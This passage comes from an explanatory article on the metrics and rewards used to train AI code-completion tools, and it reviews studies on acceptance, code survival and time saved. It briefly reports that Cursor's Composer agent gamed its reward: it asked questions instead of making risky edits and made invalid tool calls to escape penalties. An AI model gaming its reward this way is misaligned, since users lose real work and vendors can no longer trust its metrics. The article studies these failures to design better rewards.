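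GitHub had the opposite problem with next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code as well as new text at the cursor. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, sets of changes that developers submit for review. The model rarely edited unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests leave out the half-written lines and abandoned attempts that come before the finished change. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from staff volunteers, and the model trained on those recordings was the first to outperform general-purpose models at the task.

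A reward can also lead a model to avoid the work it is supposed to do, as when Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose an edit the user keeps earns 1, an edit she discards earns −1, and a question earns 0. If the model has a 40% chance of getting the edit right, editing earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking is better. If the vendor lowers the reward for a question to −0.3, editing becomes better whenever the chance of success is above 35%. Cursor has not published its formula, but Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if they had not modified the reward.

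Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. It calls tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. The model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since these never led to a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In March 2026, Cursor reported an A/B test in which edits by its agent persisted in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. It gave no starting values or margins of error. Avoiding difficult edits would also tend to raise the share that persist. If users keep 80 of 100 edits and the model stops making 20 risky ones, 10 of which they would have kept, the share rises from 80% to 87.5% (70 of 80). There is no evidence that this explains Cursor's result, but the persistence figure is hard to interpret without the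 number of edits.

### Text that nobody checked

Accepted text may stay in a file because it is right or because nobody read it carefully. *To Tab or Not to Tab* describes an experiment with Clover, a completion tool whose one-line suggestions are sometimes deliberately wrong. A student who needs `count++` to increase a counter might see `count--`, which decreases it. If she accepts the line and doesn't immediately change it, she fails an *attention check*. The researchers analysed data from 55 students in a first-year Java course, who had an hour to solve one problem and didn't know about the deliberate errors.

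Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also failed a larger share of the attention checks (rank correlation 0.73). But the share they accepted was only weakly correlated with the number of tests their programs passed (−0.10). With 55 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 in either direction to stand out from chance, so the study found no reliable link between the share of suggestions accepted and the number of tests passed.

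Part of the 0.73 correlation follows from how the researchers defined the measures, because the planted lines count as suggestions too and a student who accepts everything fails every check. But if all the students had read carefully, they would have accepted good lines and rejected the planted ones, and the correlation would have been close to zero. This suggests that some high acceptance rates came from students who weren't checking what they accepted.

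In Clover's failed checks, the planted error had already survived very briefly, because a line that a student edited straight away counted as rejected. Such edits were common. The average student accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab without immediately changing them, and accepted and modified another 17.7. The study did not track suggestions after that, so we don't know how many planted errors remained in the finished programs. A wrong counter would probably fail a test and lead the student to look for it. An error in code that no test covers could survive much longer, and a vendor that rewarded survival would count it as a success. Professional programmers may also read suggestions more carefully than first-year students do.

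### Acceptance, survival and time on task

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared acceptance and survival with how quickly people finished programming tasks. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to finish as many tasks as they could. One group worked without AI, and the others had either autocomplete or a chat window. The models are now obsolete, but few other experiments allow this comparison.

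| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Average time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter |

People without AI took about 400 seconds per task. A vendor choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller one (9% against 5%), although people worked faster with the larger. The evidence is not strong, because the difference in acceptance rates could be chance (p = 0.19), only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and the times combine autocomplete and chat users.

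Participants' opinions followed the acceptance rate. They rated CodeLlama-34b the least helpful, at 3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for CodeLlama-7b and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. This agrees with GitHub's 2022 finding that acceptance tracks how productive people feel. In the autocomplete group, 54% of the comments about CodeLlama-34b were complaints about missing context, and participants said its suggestions were often irrelevant or in the wrong programming language. Perhaps people remembered the many bad suggestions more than the time the good ones saved.

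Survival matched the times better. The researchers checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. With only three models, the match could be a coincidence. It also contrasts with GitHub's 2022 study, where the share of accepted text that survived barely correlated with users' ratings of their own productivity. But GitHub compared users of the same system, while *The RealHumanEval* compared models and timed the work, which is closer to what a vendor does when choosing a model to release.

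Later evidence also shows a gap between perceived and actual productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found more positive results for perceived productivity than for objective measures. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites an evaluation in which experienced developers felt about 20% more productive but were about 20% less productive. A vendor that replaced acceptance with user surveys would therefore probably keep some of the same bias.

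### How long AI-written code lasts

Checking whether code survives for months instead of seconds may not be more reliable, because the result can depend on how the lines are weighted. The best evidence comes from coding agents, whose work developers review as whole pull requests, so it may not carry over to autocomplete. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects. An agent's line was 17% less likely than a human's to be modified at any given moment when each pull request counted equally, but there was no significant difference when each line counted equally.

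In their example of why this choice matters, developers submit 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. Counting retained characters has the same weakness as counting lines, because a few very long acceptances can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

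In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same team tested 88 ways of doing the analysis. For agents working under human supervision, mostly Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when the team treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when it allowed for the fact that lines in the same project often change together.

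Modification isn't always a sign of failure either. In *Will It Survive?*, about 36% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes, while 38% were improvements or new features. These shares are rough, because the researchers sorted changes by keywords in the change descriptions, a method they found unreliable in a later paper. Still, a reward for unchanged text would penalize a model for code that developers found worth building on.

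### Several measures with a veto

A vendor can keep a simple target but refuse to release any model that makes another measure worse. GitHub does something similar for completions. It tracks several measures and releases a model only if statistically significant improvements hold up in live use.

It is hard to decide how large a fall should trigger the veto. A veto that required a statistically significant fall would have let through JetBrains' filters, even though the share of code that came from completion fell. Blocking every change that lowers a measure would be far too strict, because with five independent measures, a change with no real effect would lower at least one by chance 97% of the time. Even if each veto had a 5% false alarm rate, the five together would block 23% of harmless changes.

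Vendors can also conclude less from a test when they track more measures. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports a live experiment with a faster way of generating edits. Acceptance rate and characters per opportunity stayed about the same, while accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%. The faster model probably helped, since its median delay was 39% shorter. A vendor that tracked only the first two measures would have missed the gain.

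Holding out for a clear improvement takes time. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates for next edit suggestions over one summer and found none good enough to replace the model it had released in May. The results it published for its three updates also show why the choice of measures matters:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
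|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

The last column is the product of the first two changes, assuming that both are relative and that developers had the same number of opportunities. Under those assumptions, the November model raised the acceptance rate the most, but users accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. They also hid fewer suggestions, so the model probably interrupted them less. The published measures don't include the length of the edits or how long they lasted, so a veto based on this table alone would miss a drift toward trivial edits.

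### Tests and model graders

Tests check code without relying on a user's first impression. GitHub's offline benchmark inserts a model's suggestions into real projects, then builds the projects and runs their tests. But GitHub found that the results did not always match developers' preferences. Tests are also hard to use as a training reward. Masud and colleagues note that many completions are fragments that can't run on their own. Dai and colleagues decided against tests because setting up thousands of projects to build and run is difficult, and running them during training is slow. Rewarding code that runs would also encourage the unwanted repairs that Cognition described if a vendor applied the reward to half-typed files.

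For next edit suggestions, GitHub instead used a large reasoning model to grade each proposed edit against written criteria, which cover whether the edit is correct and whether the displayed change is easy to read. GitHub had first trained the suggestion model on examples of good edits. With the grader, it could also train the model to recognize bad edits, and could use code where nobody had recorded what the programmer did next. GitHub says this keeps the model training on harder cases and prevents it from "collapsing into simple scenarios", but published no measurements to test this.

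A grader needs constant maintenance. GitHub routinely checks the model's output for new kinds of unhelpful edits and updates the grader's criteria to cover them. The grader must also infer the programmer's intent from the surrounding code, so it may approve a generic edit such as `return None` that fits the context but not her plan. It may also favor familiar text, as human raters do. GitHub does not report how often the grader agreed with developers.

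### Penalties and rewards for time saved

An explicit penalty, such as GitHub's for unnecessary comments, is easy to add and understand, but the vendor has to discover a problem before penalizing it. A penalty that is too strong can also remove useful text, such as a comment that explains an unusual calculation. Mixing in human-written text or penalizing distance from the starting model limits the drift without requiring the vendor to identify each problem, but the target still rewards the same suggestions.

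A reward for time saved would cover many of these problems at once, because reading needless comments and undoing unwanted repairs both take time. A vendor could approximate it by subtracting a charge for every character the user has to read:

reward = retained characters − k × characters shown

Here *k* is the time to read a character divided by the time to type one. The next table applies this to the three suggestions, assuming that users keep everything they accept, type 4 characters a second and read every suggestion in full.

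| Reading speed | k | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 characters a second | 0.1 | 4.0 | 12 | 30 |
| 20 characters a second | 0.2 | 3.2 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 characters a second | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | −30 |

The best suggestion changes from the longest to the shortest when the reading speed falls from 20 to 10 characters a second. A vendor would therefore need a good estimate of checking time, which is hard to get. The best predictor that Mozannar and colleagues built had an R² of 0.13, which means its typical error was only about 7% smaller than the error from predicting the average time for every suggestion.

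The poor predictions may matter less for training than they seem to, because random errors largely cancel out over millions of suggestions and the vendor mainly needs the right average for each kind of suggestion. Systematic errors remain, such as understating the checking time for long blocks that programmers accept first and check later. The logs also can't show how long an accepted suggestion would have taken to write, because the programmer never wrote it.

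A vendor could measure time directly by withholding suggestions from some users at random, but such experiments need many people. In the chat groups of *The RealHumanEval*, people finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. That interval is much too wide for choosing between slightly different suggestion lengths, and Cursor updates its Tab model more than ten times a day, too often to run a large experiment for each update. A vendor could more practically run a large timing experiment occasionally, set *k* from the result, and train on the formula in between.

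### Which problems each remedy could catch

No public study has tested these remedies against one another. The following comparison is therefore a judgment based on how each one works.

| Remedy | Needless comments | Unwanted repairs | Avoided edits | Unread errors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures with a veto | Only if one measure covers them | Yes, if users reject them | Yes, if one measure counts edits | No | Slow, and can miss small losses |
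| Tests | No | No, and may encourage them | Yes, if the task requires an edit | Only those the tests cover | Many completions can't run alone |
| Model grader | Yes, if the criteria mention them | Yes, if the criteria mention them | Yes, if it also grades inaction | Some | Needs constant updating |
| Explicit penalties | Yes | Yes, once the vendor notices | Yes, once the vendor notices | No | Can remove useful text |
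| Reward for time saved | Yes | Yes | Yes, if delays count | Only if later repairs count | Time is hard to measure |

Unread errors are the hardest to catch because neither the user's reaction nor a short survival check reveals them. Clover could detect them because the researchers had planted them. A vendor could hardly plant errors in its customers' code, so it would have to rely on tests, graders or repairs that come long after the suggestion.
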